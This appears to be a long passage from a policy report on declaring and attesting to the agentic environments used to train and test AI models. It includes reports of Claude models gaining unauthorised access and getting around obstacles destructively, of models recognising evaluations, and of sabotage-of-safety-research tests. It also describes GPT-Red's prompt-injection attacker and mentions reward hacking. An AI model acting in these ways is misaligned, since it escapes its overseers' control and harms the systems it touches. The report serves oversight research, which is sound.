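Kulak's method also shows how a developer could exploit the exemption. Each of the 4,000 specialists was trained from scratch in one environment, so all of them would be exempt. LDM-v0 learned by imitating them and did no reinforcement learning itself, so a search for reinforcement-learning runs would find only the specialists. To close this gap, the duty to declare recordings of agents at work must cover recordings from exempt systems whenever a developer uses them to train another network.

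## Telling training from evaluation and red-teaming

An environment's files can't show whether a developer trained a model in it or only tested one. Prime Intellect calls reinforcement-learning environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing" and keeps its training software in a separate package. CUBE packages can also serve either purpose.

*Red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, uses much the same software. Each scenario in *OpenART* (2026), a system for red-teaming agents, has an ordinary task, a working environment and a hidden rule that separates safe from unsafe behaviour. The rule works as a grader, and a developer could use its output as a reward. *Safactory* (2026) describes an agent-training platform whose question-answering environment also hosts multi-turn red-team tests. The model may also find it hard to tell training from testing.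 A system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 has a section on suspicion of being evaluated in training environments.

The UK AI Security Institute built its open-source framework Inspect for evaluation, but a test in Inspect leaves many of the same artifacts as training. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a *solver* that has the model attempt each item, and a *scorer* that marks the result. The model can take many turns and run commands in Docker containers. Using Inspect to test a model on the calendar bug would leave a container image, a list of tools, a grader and a folder of rollouts. In Inspect, *epochs* are repeated passes over a dataset. The word is also the usual term for passes over training data, so searching settings files for it would produce false alarms. Inspect doesn't update weights, but a developer could pass its rollouts and scores to a program that does. Finding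 Inspect on a server is therefore fair evidence of testing but does little to rule out training.

### Signs of training and their innocent explanations

| Sign of training | Innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Records show that a weight update used the scores | Almost none | Very strong |
| The rollouts include token identifiers and probabilities | Debugging, or research on how a model responds to attacks | Fairly strong |
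| A training account or project requested the sandbox | Training jobs also run tests | Moderate |
| The model made many attempts at each task | Repetition gives a more reliable score | Weak |
| The task isn't on the developer's held-out list | The list is out of date, or nobody has used the task | Weak |

By definition, only training updates a model's weights, so an inspector has to check whether each rollout contributed to an update. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek periodically tests a model while training it. Both kinds of rollout follow a similar path through the sandboxes, so proof that a rollout came from a training job doesn't show that it was used to update the weights. To establish that, the inspector needs the list of rollouts that went into each update.

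The *number of attempts* is much less useful. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. If OpenAI ran each of the 500 tasks 64 times, it made 32,000 attempts without training on any of them, more than twice as many as Mehta and colleagues made in their complete training run.

*Token identifiers*, the numbers that stand for the tokens a model wrote, are a better clue. A harness works with text messages, and converting a message back into tokens may not give the same tokens the model chose. Fireworks AI, which sells training services, therefore uses the original identifiers and their probabilities. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a standard for saving rollouts, has optional fields for both. Harbor added the field for output token identifiers "for RL training".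 The longest worked example of ATIF, in which an agent looks up Alphabet's share price, includes token counts and costs but omits these fields.

An inspector should check whether the fields contain data, because the format has many uses. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* documents a plugin that saves files in this format for monitoring agents, and Transluce's *Harbor* explains how to import them into an analysis tool. Evaluation code in one of the Go programming language's repositories defines the same optional fields.

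Empty fields don't rule out training either. Imitation learning can work from the text alone, and the training software may keep the token data elsewhere. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how TRL, a training library, trains on Harbor tasks by controlling each turn from outside the sandbox and capturing the tokens and probabilities itself. TRL doesn't support agents that are installed in the container and run on their own. An installed agent is therefore weak evidence of testing, although Huawei's LEGO-RL runs agents inside the sandbox during training.

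Records from steps closer to the weight update are stronger evidence of training. rLLM, another training library, groups rollouts that training should compare. A tester might also group attempts by task, but would have little reason to calculate each attempt's advantage.

*Accounts and projects* help only if the developer keeps separate ones for training and evaluation. DeepSeek's system lets authorised users, including agents and harnesses, create projects within projects and pass on part of their computing allowance. A project with "eval" in its name could therefore belong to a training job. The name is stronger evidence of evaluation if the training software has no permission to use that project.

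Whether a task is *held out*, meaning reserved for testing, depends on the model. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on attempts that the researchers collected and scored for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then tested the trained agents in nearly the same way on 72 tasks, with a different language model as the judge. They chose the 72 tasks using a random seed and repeated this with three seeds, so a task could be held out for one model and used to train another. An inventory entry that says "held out" without naming the model would be ambiguous.

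A test's date can resolve some of these doubts, since a model cannot have trained on a task created after its training ended. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and how its honeypot evaluation, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to training. An inspector could check a claim that a test was built after training against the history of the test's files. Later training could still include the test, so the date rules out training on it only for model versions that predate the test.

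### What the SWE-bench Verified audit proved

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, shows how a test can end up in training data without anyone training in its environment. The audited benchmark draws its bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. It gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, correct fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. A judging model rated how much new, task-specific information the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

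All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word and identified the file and function it came from. Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model did this, so the audit doesn't show how much of the benchmark each one had memorised.

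Memorised fixes also do not show that anybody used the benchmark's containers for reinforcement learning. The projects and their fixes are public, and many developers train on public code, so a model could learn a fix without entering a sandbox. An inspector who treated memorised fixes as proof of agent training would accuse developers that had only collected text. Amazon did run reinforcement learning on these tasks, and the evidence is in its sandbox and training records. Outside testers also have the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses 484 of the 500 in its own evaluations, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

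The audit also gave developers a reason to stop using the benchmark as a test. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in another audit that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. A developer that retires a test loses its main reason for keeping the tasks out of training. An "evaluation only" entry that was correct when the developer wrote it could therefore be false a month later, even if the files haven't changed.

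### Red-team environments in training

OpenAI has combined red-teaming with training on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to hijack an agent. OpenAI converted tasks it already used to measure or train other abilities into red-team environments. In each one, an attacking model could alter a limited part of what a defending model would see, such as one tool response. OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker for causing a valid failure and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

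OpenAI used the finished attacker both to generate training prompts for GPT-5.6 and to evaluate that model. An inspector who found the attacker's software beside a production model could therefore conclude that OpenAI was testing the model, training it, or both.

Even within one training job, some of the defender's attempts aren't used to train it. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and the system discards the defender's responses to those drafts. Sandbox records could therefore show several similar attempts by the defender a few minutes apart, with only the last contributing to its weight update. The attacker also often receives the defender's token probabilities, so the probabilities from a discarded attempt may have been recorded for the attacker's use rather than to train the defender.

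Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, during its development, revealed behaviour such as gaining unauthorised access and getting around obstacles destructively. The company added several reinforcement-learning environments designed to provoke and penalise such behaviour. In some, the model takes over a transcript that already contains the misbehaviour, so that it learns to admit what happened and avoid making things worse. These environments give no reward for completing the task. An inspector who read the files would probably mistake these environments for safety tests.

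Anthropic says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training and designed the new training environments to differ from them. It says it also excluded public test datasets by searching for *canary strings*, distinctive pieces of text that mark a document as unsuitable for training. These claims are self-reported, but they are specific enough for an inspector with access to the files to check.

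The same report describes a use that falls between training and evaluation. When monitoring reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple test that recreates it and tries different remedies until the model does better on the test. The training data for the remedy comes from elsewhere. The test's scores never go directly into a weight update, but they influence which training data Anthropic chooses. A rule that counted only direct updates as training would class this use as evaluation, even though the test affects the finished model.

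xAI also trains against unwanted behaviour. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how severe the behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly, partly in environments built to provoke it. With three large developers doing this, an inspector shouldn't accept "safety" as a reason to assume that an environment was never used for training.

### Separate registries and advance commitments

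A developer could keep its training and evaluation environments in separate registries. This would help most if the training machines were not permitted to download from the evaluation registry. The download logs would then show any exceptions, and an inspector could compare the two registries for identical or very similar tasks.

Keeping training environments and evaluations in separate registries duplicates work, because the developer has to correct every shared grader twice. If a correction reaches only one registry, the scores become harder to compare. Prime Intellect built its hub partly because it thought open-source projects were wrong to treat environments and evaluations as fundamentally different. Separation also fails if an employee copies a task from one registry to the other by hand.

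Another remedy is for the developer to *commit to held-out tasks in advance*. Before training starts, it gives the regulator a digest of each reserved task combined with a secret random number, which prevents anyone from identifying the task by guessing. After training, it reveals the tasks and numbers to the inspector, who recalculates the digests. A match proves that the task existed when the regulator received the digest and hasn't changed since, but the model could still have trained on it, so the inspector also has to search the training records for the task and close variants.

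Scores can provide a further check. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve SWE-bench tasks they had seen in training. If a model did much better on the committed tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty, an inspector would have reason to examine the training data more closely. Producing good new tasks is expensive, though, and judging whether they are equally difficult takes skill.

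Commitments also make faulty tests awkward to fix, because each correction changes the test's digest. Developers would probably need to make many corrections, given the number of faults in SWE-bench Verified. The regulator would have to accept the amended versions and keep the originals for comparison. Tests written after training don't need a commitment, only a reliable date.

Some measures that protect tests also make inspections harder. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published datasets and having experts write new tasks privately. Both reduce the chance that a model will see the answers in its training data, but they hide the tasks from an inspector who searches public catalogues.

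### Declaring by use or by possession

A *use-based* rule requires a developer to declare only the agentic environments in which it has trained a model, while a *possession-based* rule requires it to declare every agentic environment it holds, whatever the purpose. The use-based list would be shorter and more relevant to what a model learned. But if an inspector found an undeclared environment, the developer could say it was only for testing, and the developer would hold the records needed to disprove this. Under a possession-based rule, the inspector could establish the omission just by finding an environment that isn't on the list.

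Possession also covers environments that change purpose, such as a retired benchmark, and accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Accidents during testing can be as serious as those during training.

Taken literally, the rule would require a developer to declare every package an employee downloaded out of curiosity. A sensible version would require only a short entry, with a name, digest and source, for environments in which no model had run. The developer would have to file a full entry once it ran a model in the environment for any purpose. It would still have to record each use, but an inspector could ask why an environment was missing from the list without first proving that it had been used for training.

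Safety teams may create thousands of variants of a test, so they could reasonably worry about the paperwork. If software creates red-team environments from existing tasks, as at OpenAI, one entry could describe the conversion and refer to the original tasks, which would avoid much of that paperwork.

The need to keep tests secret is a more serious problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether a model working as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory will sabotage safety research. It also examines whether models can tell evaluation from ordinary use. If the details of such tests reached a developer's training team, or a public inventory that later became training text, a model could learn to behave well only in those scenarios. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to declare its tests directly to the regulator,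 with the contents sealed. An evaluator that trains no models might need no inventory at all.

Requiring laboratories to declare agentic environments could also discourage useful tests, such as those of Scientist AI's guardrail, if laboratories feared that a declaration would be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. Under the rule, declaring an environment should not count as evidence of a violation, though hiding one should.

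Exempting all safety work would leave too large a gap in the inventory, even though it would remove these burdens. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red the largest documented safety training run for a language model. It used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs after pretraining, and it produced an agent that found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did. A safety exemption would have left that agent's training environments out of the inventory.

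## Writing an inventory entry and attesting to it

A developer that has to declare an environment needs an agreed way to describe it. Software companies already write a similar document, the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which lists a product's components. An SBOM for the harness in the calendar task would list the harness, the Python libraries it uses, the libraries those libraries use, and the version of each. Companies use SBOMs mainly to deal with security flaws. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that library.

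The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set the first minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2021. It asked for seven fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its dependencies, the SBOM's author and the time of writing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other American and foreign agencies published the current list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026. It has 17 fields. Eight describe each component and now include a digest and a licence. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author's signature, the tool that generated it, and whether it was generated before, during or after the software was built.

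The American list creates no legal duty (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, however, will make SBOMs mandatory for software products from December 2027 (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*).

CISA wants whoever writes an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, a rule that would suit an environment inventory well. A developer with a confidential vendor contract could mark the vendor's name as withheld, and an inspector would know to ask for it. The American guidance also lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code. This suits environments badly because much of an environment consists of such files, including the written instructions and the data the model works on. A developer could follow the guidance exactly and still list the harness but none of the tasks.

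### Bills of materials for AI

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the software-security non-profit OWASP. Both store the list as structured text that programs can read, and both now cover AI. SPDX 3.0 added separate sets of fields for AI systems and datasets. Its "trainedOn" and "testedOn" relationships link a model to other items, and one field records whether a system can act without human involvement. CycloneDX has component types for models and data, and a section for a *model card*, a summary of how a model works and what it is for. The model card can record that a model learned by reinforcement learning, but it has no field for the environment.

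The most detailed official guidance on AI has the same gap. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 voluntary minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". They fall into seven groups, covering the document itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the developer would give a digest of the weights, any earlier models used for distillation or fine-tuning, and the training techniques, including the name of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each dataset, the developer would give a digest, the origin and the intended use, such as fine-tuning or evaluation.

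An inspector could learn from such a document that a developer had trained a model with GRPO, but not whether the training involved solving maths problems or repairing code over a hundred turns. A developer might list an environment's tasks as a dataset and its harness as supporting software, without showing that they belong together. The group also considered including an element for a system's autonomy but left it out, partly because some countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules instead. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026), so a later version could include environments.

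### A sample entry

The entry below is invented, including the company, the model and the shortened digests. It describes a collection of repository-repair tasks like the calendar bug. The last column shows whether an existing format has a suitable field. "SBOM" means SPDX or CycloneDX, and the other names refer to the environment standards covered earlier.

| Field | Invented entry | Existing field? |
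|---|---|---|
| Name and version | leap-repair 2.3.0, from Example Lab | SBOM |
| Package digest | sha256:8c1f… | SBOM |
| Container images | Attempt image sha256:41be…; grading image sha256:d07a… | SBOM |
| Files added at launch | Coding harness sha256:92c4…; command server sha256:b6e0… | SBOM for the digests; the time of addition is new |
| Tools | One, which runs any shell command and can change files | CUBE and MCP |
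| Network | Outbound traffic blocked except to an internal copy of PyPI; tested from inside the sandbox on 1 September 2026 | Mostly new |
| State | Files persist between turns; sandbox deleted after each episode; no linked episodes | NeMo Gym, in part |
| Turn limit | 150; the longest recorded episode had 150 turns and 412 commands | Gymnasium for the limit; the record is new |
| Grader | Unit tests, pass or fail, sha256:5e77…; reads the repository but not the model's messages | SBOM for the digest, NeMo Gym for the type; the input is new |
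| Tasks | 1,200, of which 100 are reserved for testing Example-2 | CUBE for the count; the reservation is new |
| Origin | 900 tasks from a vendor, 300 written by staff | SBOM |
| Permitted uses | Reinforcement learning and evaluation; the vendor's contract forbids resale | New, apart from the licence |
| Models trained | Example-2, from weights sha256:c3d9…, by reinforcement learning, 2–9 September 2026, 8,800 rollouts | SPDX for the link to the model; the rest is new |
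| Tier | 3 | New |

Existing SBOM formats identify files well. The new fields mostly describe what a model could do with those files and what the developer did with the model. A regulator could add these fields to the existing formats, because CycloneDX lets authors add their own named properties and SPDX allows extensions. The regulator would need to standardize the fields' names and meanings, since a program that reads SBOMs can't interpret a property called "state" unless every developer uses it the same way.

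An inspector can check several rows against each other. Eight attempts at each of the 1,100 training tasks would give 8,800 rollouts, which matches the entry. A total of 9,600 would suggest that the developer had also trained on the 100 reserved tasks. The model ran 412 commands in one episode of 150 turns, which shows that it was running scripts, so the turn limit understates how much it could do without supervision.

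The developer should keep the list of trained models in a separate file from the description of the environment. If both were in one file, each run would change the file's digest, and the developer would have to sign the whole description again. (Environments that software generates in large numbers raise a different problem, which the next section covers.)

### From a digest to a signed statement

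A spreadsheet entry is easy to alter after an inspection begins. An *attestation* makes later changes detectable and ties the entry to whoever signed it. Suppose Example Lab wants to attest that it used the leap-repair package to train Example-2.

The developer first computes the package's digest with a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The developer then writes a *statement* containing the digest and a claim, in this case that it used the package for reinforcement learning on Example-2 between two dates.

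Next, it signs the statement with a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In symbols, for a file $f$ and a claim $c$:

$$d = H(f), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{private}}(d, c), \qquad \text{Verify}_{\text{public}}(d, c, \sigma) = \text{true}$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d$ the digest and $\sigma$ the signature. Changing the file causes a digest mismatch, and changing the claim causes the verification to fail.

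Finally, the developer sends a record of the signature to a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The log, or a separate timestamping service, shows the latest time the developer could have signed, so Example Lab couldn't write a statement in December and backdate it to September. It could still wait until December to declare a September run, so a rule would need a deadline as well as a log.

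*in-toto*, an open framework for securing the steps of software production, provides a standard form for the statement, with parts for the file's name and digest, the type of claim, and the claim itself. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key made this claim about this exact file, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. A project's owner can also use in-toto to sign a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform them. An inspector could then confirm that an authorised reviewer had signed off leap-repair after it was built and before it was used in training, though not that the reviewer had checked it carefully.

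*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for claims about a file's *provenance*, meaning the source code, build system and other inputs that produced it. At its first build level, a provenance record exists but anyone could have forged it. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key away from the people who run builds. With a third-level record, an inspector who trusts the service can be confident that the leap-repair package came from a particular version of the source code, so reading that source amounts to reading the packaged program. The record wouldn't show that the code was harmless or that anyone had trained a model with it.

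*Sigstore* handles signing and logging. A signer proves control of an account, such as a company email address or an automated build job, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, so nobody has to guard a private key for years. A Sigstore signature with its log entry proves that someone in control of that account signed that digest at about that time, but not that the company had authorised the person to make the declaration.

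These tools could be extended from building software to training models. In a SLSA-style record for a training run, the finished weights would replace the built package, and the environments would be listed among the inputs. But SLSA records are trustworthy largely because the build service is independent of the software's author, and a large laboratory trains on its own cluster. Keeping the signing key away from researchers would stop an employee from forging the record, but the company could still forge it. The record would be much more trustworthy if a cloud company or the regulator held the key.

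Making the log public would also be a problem because competitors could count the entries and see how quickly a laboratory was adding environments, even if the log held only digests. A regulator could instead keep the log private and publish a single digest of the whole log each week, which would let outsiders detect later changes without seeing any entries.

### Errors in real bills of materials

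CISA's 2026 guidance replaces an earlier rule about tolerating mistakes on the grounds that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but that expectation looks optimistic given recent measurements.

Prado and colleagues tested three popular SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each SBOM with the project's *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every package in an installation. With all lockfiles available, the generators listed these average shares of the packages:

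| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, and for Rust projects cdxgen matched only 3.2% of the packages in the reference list. None of the three tools ever filled in the supplier field, which the NTIA had required since 2021.

Most of the differences came from the generators' design choices. Syft and Trivy leave out many packages that programmers use only for development and testing. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 others. In the Rust test with all lockfiles available, every package that cdxgen missed was in a folder that cdxgen skips by name, such as "examples", "docs" or "tests".

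These choices can make sense for a product, since customers never run its tests. But in a training environment the tests are often the grader, so a developer could run a respected generator on a repair environment and get a list that omits the code that decides the reward. The regulator would have to specify the generator and its settings, or at least require a separate entry for the grader. Prado and colleagues suggest that SBOMs should record each component's role and how the generator found it, which would also help here.

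A larger comparison found even less agreement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, generated 55,444 SBOMs with six tools from 3,287 code repositories in C/C++, Java and Python. They divided the number of packages that two tools both listed by the length of the longer list:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{packages on both lists}}{\max(\text{packages on list A},\ \text{packages on list B})}$$

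The average for each language was between 7.84% and 12.77%. This measure gives low scores to tools with different scopes. If one tool lists 100 packages and another lists only 20 of them, their agreement is 20% even though the lists don't contradict each other. The low figures mean that an inspector can't check one tool's list simply by running another tool, but not that about 90% of entries were wrong. The tools' results also differed from those of their own versions from a year earlier, and the tools gave the right licence for fewer than 20% of packages.

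Some of the missing information was never in the source files. Wang and colleagues listed the packages for 100 Python projects by hand and found no explicit version for 74.4% of the packages. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, also found missing suppliers and incomplete versions. Developers would avoid much of this trouble by recording versions and digests when they build an environment, because no program would have to reconstruct them later.

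Someone could also deliberately manipulate an SBOM by writing a project's files so that the generator misreads them, according to work described in the literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025). An inspector should therefore regenerate a sample of SBOMs from the original files with more than one tool and ask the developer to explain any differences.

### Accurate entries in an incomplete list

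The main weakness of any declaration is that it can leave environments out, and better generators and valid signatures would not fix that. A developer with 200 environments could sign accurate entries for only 150 of them. Every digest would match and every signature would verify, so an inspector who checked only the entries would find nothing wrong.

CISA explicitly leaves the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM outside its minimum elements. Yet it also wants a company to be able to conclude that a newly found flaw doesn't affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component, and that conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete. An inspector would face the same problem with an inventory that listed no tier 4 environments, because the developer might have none or might have left them out. Software makers usually have little to gain from hiding a library, but a developer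 under a tool-only rule might have a lot to gain from hiding an environment. The error rates above come from ordinary projects, so they are weak evidence of how often developers would leave environments out on purpose.

A rule could require a senior officer to sign a declaration that the inventory contains every agentic environment held by the company and its subsidiaries on a given date, and to state the number of entries. Leaving one out would then make the declaration false, and the officer would have to answer for it if an inspector later found an unlisted environment created before that date. Each new inventory could also contain the digest of the previous one, so that the developer couldn't remove an old entry unnoticed. Neither measure would reveal a hidden environment, but a later section covers tests that might.

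### What developers already track

Some evidence suggests that a large laboratory would not have to start such an inventory from scratch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused "higher-risk RL environments" for unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed a newer version of the monitoring software.

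Anthropic must have had some way to sort environments by risk and apply the result to its training runs, since it paused only part of its training. It hasn't published the categories or the number of environments in each. The pause followed incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems, so Anthropic may have sorted its environments by the danger of an accident during training. That order could differ greatly from the tiers, which mostly reflect what a model learns. For example, a simulated customer-service environment could be at tier 3 but pose almost no danger to outside computers.

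An earlier episode is better evidence that Anthropic could keep an inventory. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month because it had begun creating environments faster than it could check them. It introduced a common specification for environments and rewards, and asked each environment's owner to test and fix it. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before another training run. Calculating that percentage requires a count of the environments in use, and their owners are obvious people to sign the inventory entries.

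In the same account, Anthropic reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A reviewer who made this mistake would have signed an incorrect statement in good faith.

OpenAI also sorts its work by risk, requiring its strictest security for any work that involves its Astra models or cybersecurity. It has kept many jobs paused until they meet that standard. This is weaker evidence of an inventory, because OpenAI could apply the rule by checking each job's model and subject, without a list of environments.

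Anthropic's review requirement suggests a way to make omissions harder. The training software could block any environment without a valid signed entry, much as some companies' computing clusters already block unsigned container images. An employee who forgot to declare an environment could not train on it, so accidental omissions would become rare. A company that wanted to hide an environment could still switch the check off or train on a cluster without it.

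## Declaring environments that are generated by software

An inventory with one entry per environment works only if the developer can complete it. Developers can reasonably be expected to do this for environments that people build by hand or that they buy from vendors. But software can now generate a new environment whenever a training run needs one. Some of these programs can generate too many environments to list, and some produce environments whose content isn't determined until training has started.

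### Procedural generators

A *procedural generator* is an ordinary program that builds a task from a *seed*, a number that fixes all its random choices. Game developers used this method long before machine learning researchers did. Rogue, a computer game from around 1980, drew a new dungeon for each playthrough. Procgen, a research collection of 16 simple video games, makes a new level from each seed so that a program can't succeed by memorising levels. Reasoning Gym does much the same for puzzles. In all of these, people wrote the rules and the generator only varies the details.

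A generator for calendar bugs might have five settings: the programming language, the kind of date error, the length of the program, the number of tests and the amount of misleading documentation. If each setting has ten values and the generator accepts a million seeds, the number of possible tasks is

$$10^5 \times 10^6 = 10^{11}$$

or 100 billion. An inspector who read one task per second would need about 3,200 years, and a list of their 32-byte digests alone would fill 3.2 terabytes. The developer would never use most of them. A run the size of the one by Mehta and colleagues, with 1,700 tasks, would use about one in 59 million.

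The total is also a poor measure of variety. A generator of addition problems with two two-digit numbers can produce only 8,100 different problems, however many seeds it accepts.

The obvious solution is to declare the generator, its version, its settings and the seeds. If $G_v$ is version $v$ of the generator, $c$ the settings and $s$ the seed, then the task is

$$x = G_v(c, s)$$

and anyone with the right-hand side can recreate $x$. At 20 bytes per task, the settings and seeds for 1,700 tasks would take 34 kilobytes. An inspector could pick some of them, run the generator and compare the results with the tasks in the developer's rollouts.

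Declaring a generator and its seeds works only if the same seed always gives the same task. That will not hold if the generator checks the time or downloads data, and an update to a software library can also change what a seed produces. The declaration should therefore include the digest of the container image in which the generator ran. It should also list the seeds that the developer used, since a permitted range ("0 to 999,999") doesn't show which ones were used. Developers can easily hold out some seeds for testing, but two seeds can give the same task, so the inspector should compare the tasks themselves.

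### Pipelines that convert repositories

Repository-repair tasks come from existing code, so a list of them is finite at any given date. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, describes collecting millions of pairs of bug reports and the code changes that resolved them from GitHub. DeepSeek filtered for pairs with a reasonable description, a related fix and some tests. A software agent then installed the necessary packages and ran the tests. DeepSeek accepted the result only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had already passed. This produced tens of thousands of environments in Python, Java, C++ and other languages.

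Rerunning this pipeline a year later could give different results, because repositories and packages disappear and a language model did the installation. But the developer can list the tasks the pipeline produced, with the repository, the commit, and the digests of the image and tests for each one. Software can write these records, and one inventory entry can point to the file that contains them.

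### A thousand environments written by a model

Language models can also write environments from scratch. Agent World Model is the pipeline that Wang and colleagues used to create the imitation shops and travel sites in the earlier comparison of graders. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes other apps and services. Filters keep those that create, change and delete records, remove close duplicates and limit the most common categories. This left 1,000 scenarios.
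2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario, on the assumption that the user has already logged in.
3. It designs a database that could support those tasks and fills it with invented records.
4. It specifies the tools and writes Python code for them. The model being trained calls the tools through MCP.
5. For each task, it writes the code part of the grader.

The pipeline tests the generated databases and code by running them. If something fails, it sends GPT-5 the error message and requests a correction, up to five times. The finished environments average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and 100 of them cost about $57 to generate. They differ a lot, and a comparison of their code found no duplicate functions across environments.

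Generated environments also contain many mistakes. Two language models checked a sample of 100 and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, but classified only 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks as blocked by those bugs.

Developers have good reason to generate environments in this way instead of having a model simulate the tools. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each method on the same tasks. At every size, the models trained with generated code had better overall results on all three benchmarks. Generated code was also faster, because a simulator has to call a language model at every step.

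### How many environments developers report

DeepSeek has published a breakdown of the agent tasks behind version 3.2 of its model:

| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Written by software |
| General | 4,417 | Written by software | Written by software |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |

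"Real" here means that the model used working tools, such as a web search service. According to the table, the generated environments hosted only the 4,417 general tasks, about 5% of the total. There were 1,827 of these environments, with an average of about 2.4 tasks each. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* could suggest that they hosted all the prompts, because it mentions over 1,800 generated environments and 85,000 prompts together.

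That number also leaves some out. DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning on a larger set and then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A list of the 1,827 survivors would be accurate as a list of what DeepSeek kept but incomplete as a list of what it had trained on. (These omissions may not matter much, since a task that the model always fails teaches it nothing.)

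Researchers have since reported larger collections. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. It is unrelated to Agent World Model. In September, *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported 3,300 environments at one to three cents each, or less than $100 in total. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of one simple website copy at about $20,000. The products are hardly equivalent, but at a few cents per environment a developer has little reason to stop at a few thousand, and no vendor will have invoiced for them.

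A raw count of generated environments can include some that don't work. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites for shops, banks, schools and similar organisations. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be carried out. The rest failed for reasons such as broken links, missing buttons or contradictory records. Simple automatic checks raised the figure to 53.2%, and a longer process of checking and repair raised it to 94.8%. An inventory should therefore describe the repaired websites and count the repair software as part of the generator, because an inspector who received only the raw output would be reading websites that the model being trained never used.

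### Instance, template, generator or family

The developer could declare generated environments at any of four levels. An *instance* is one task, such as a calendar program produced from one seed. A *template* is the pattern behind many instances, such as a program that mishandles leap years, with blanks for the language and dates. The *generator* is the software that fills in the templates. A *family* is a group of tasks with the same underlying rules, whichever generator produced them.

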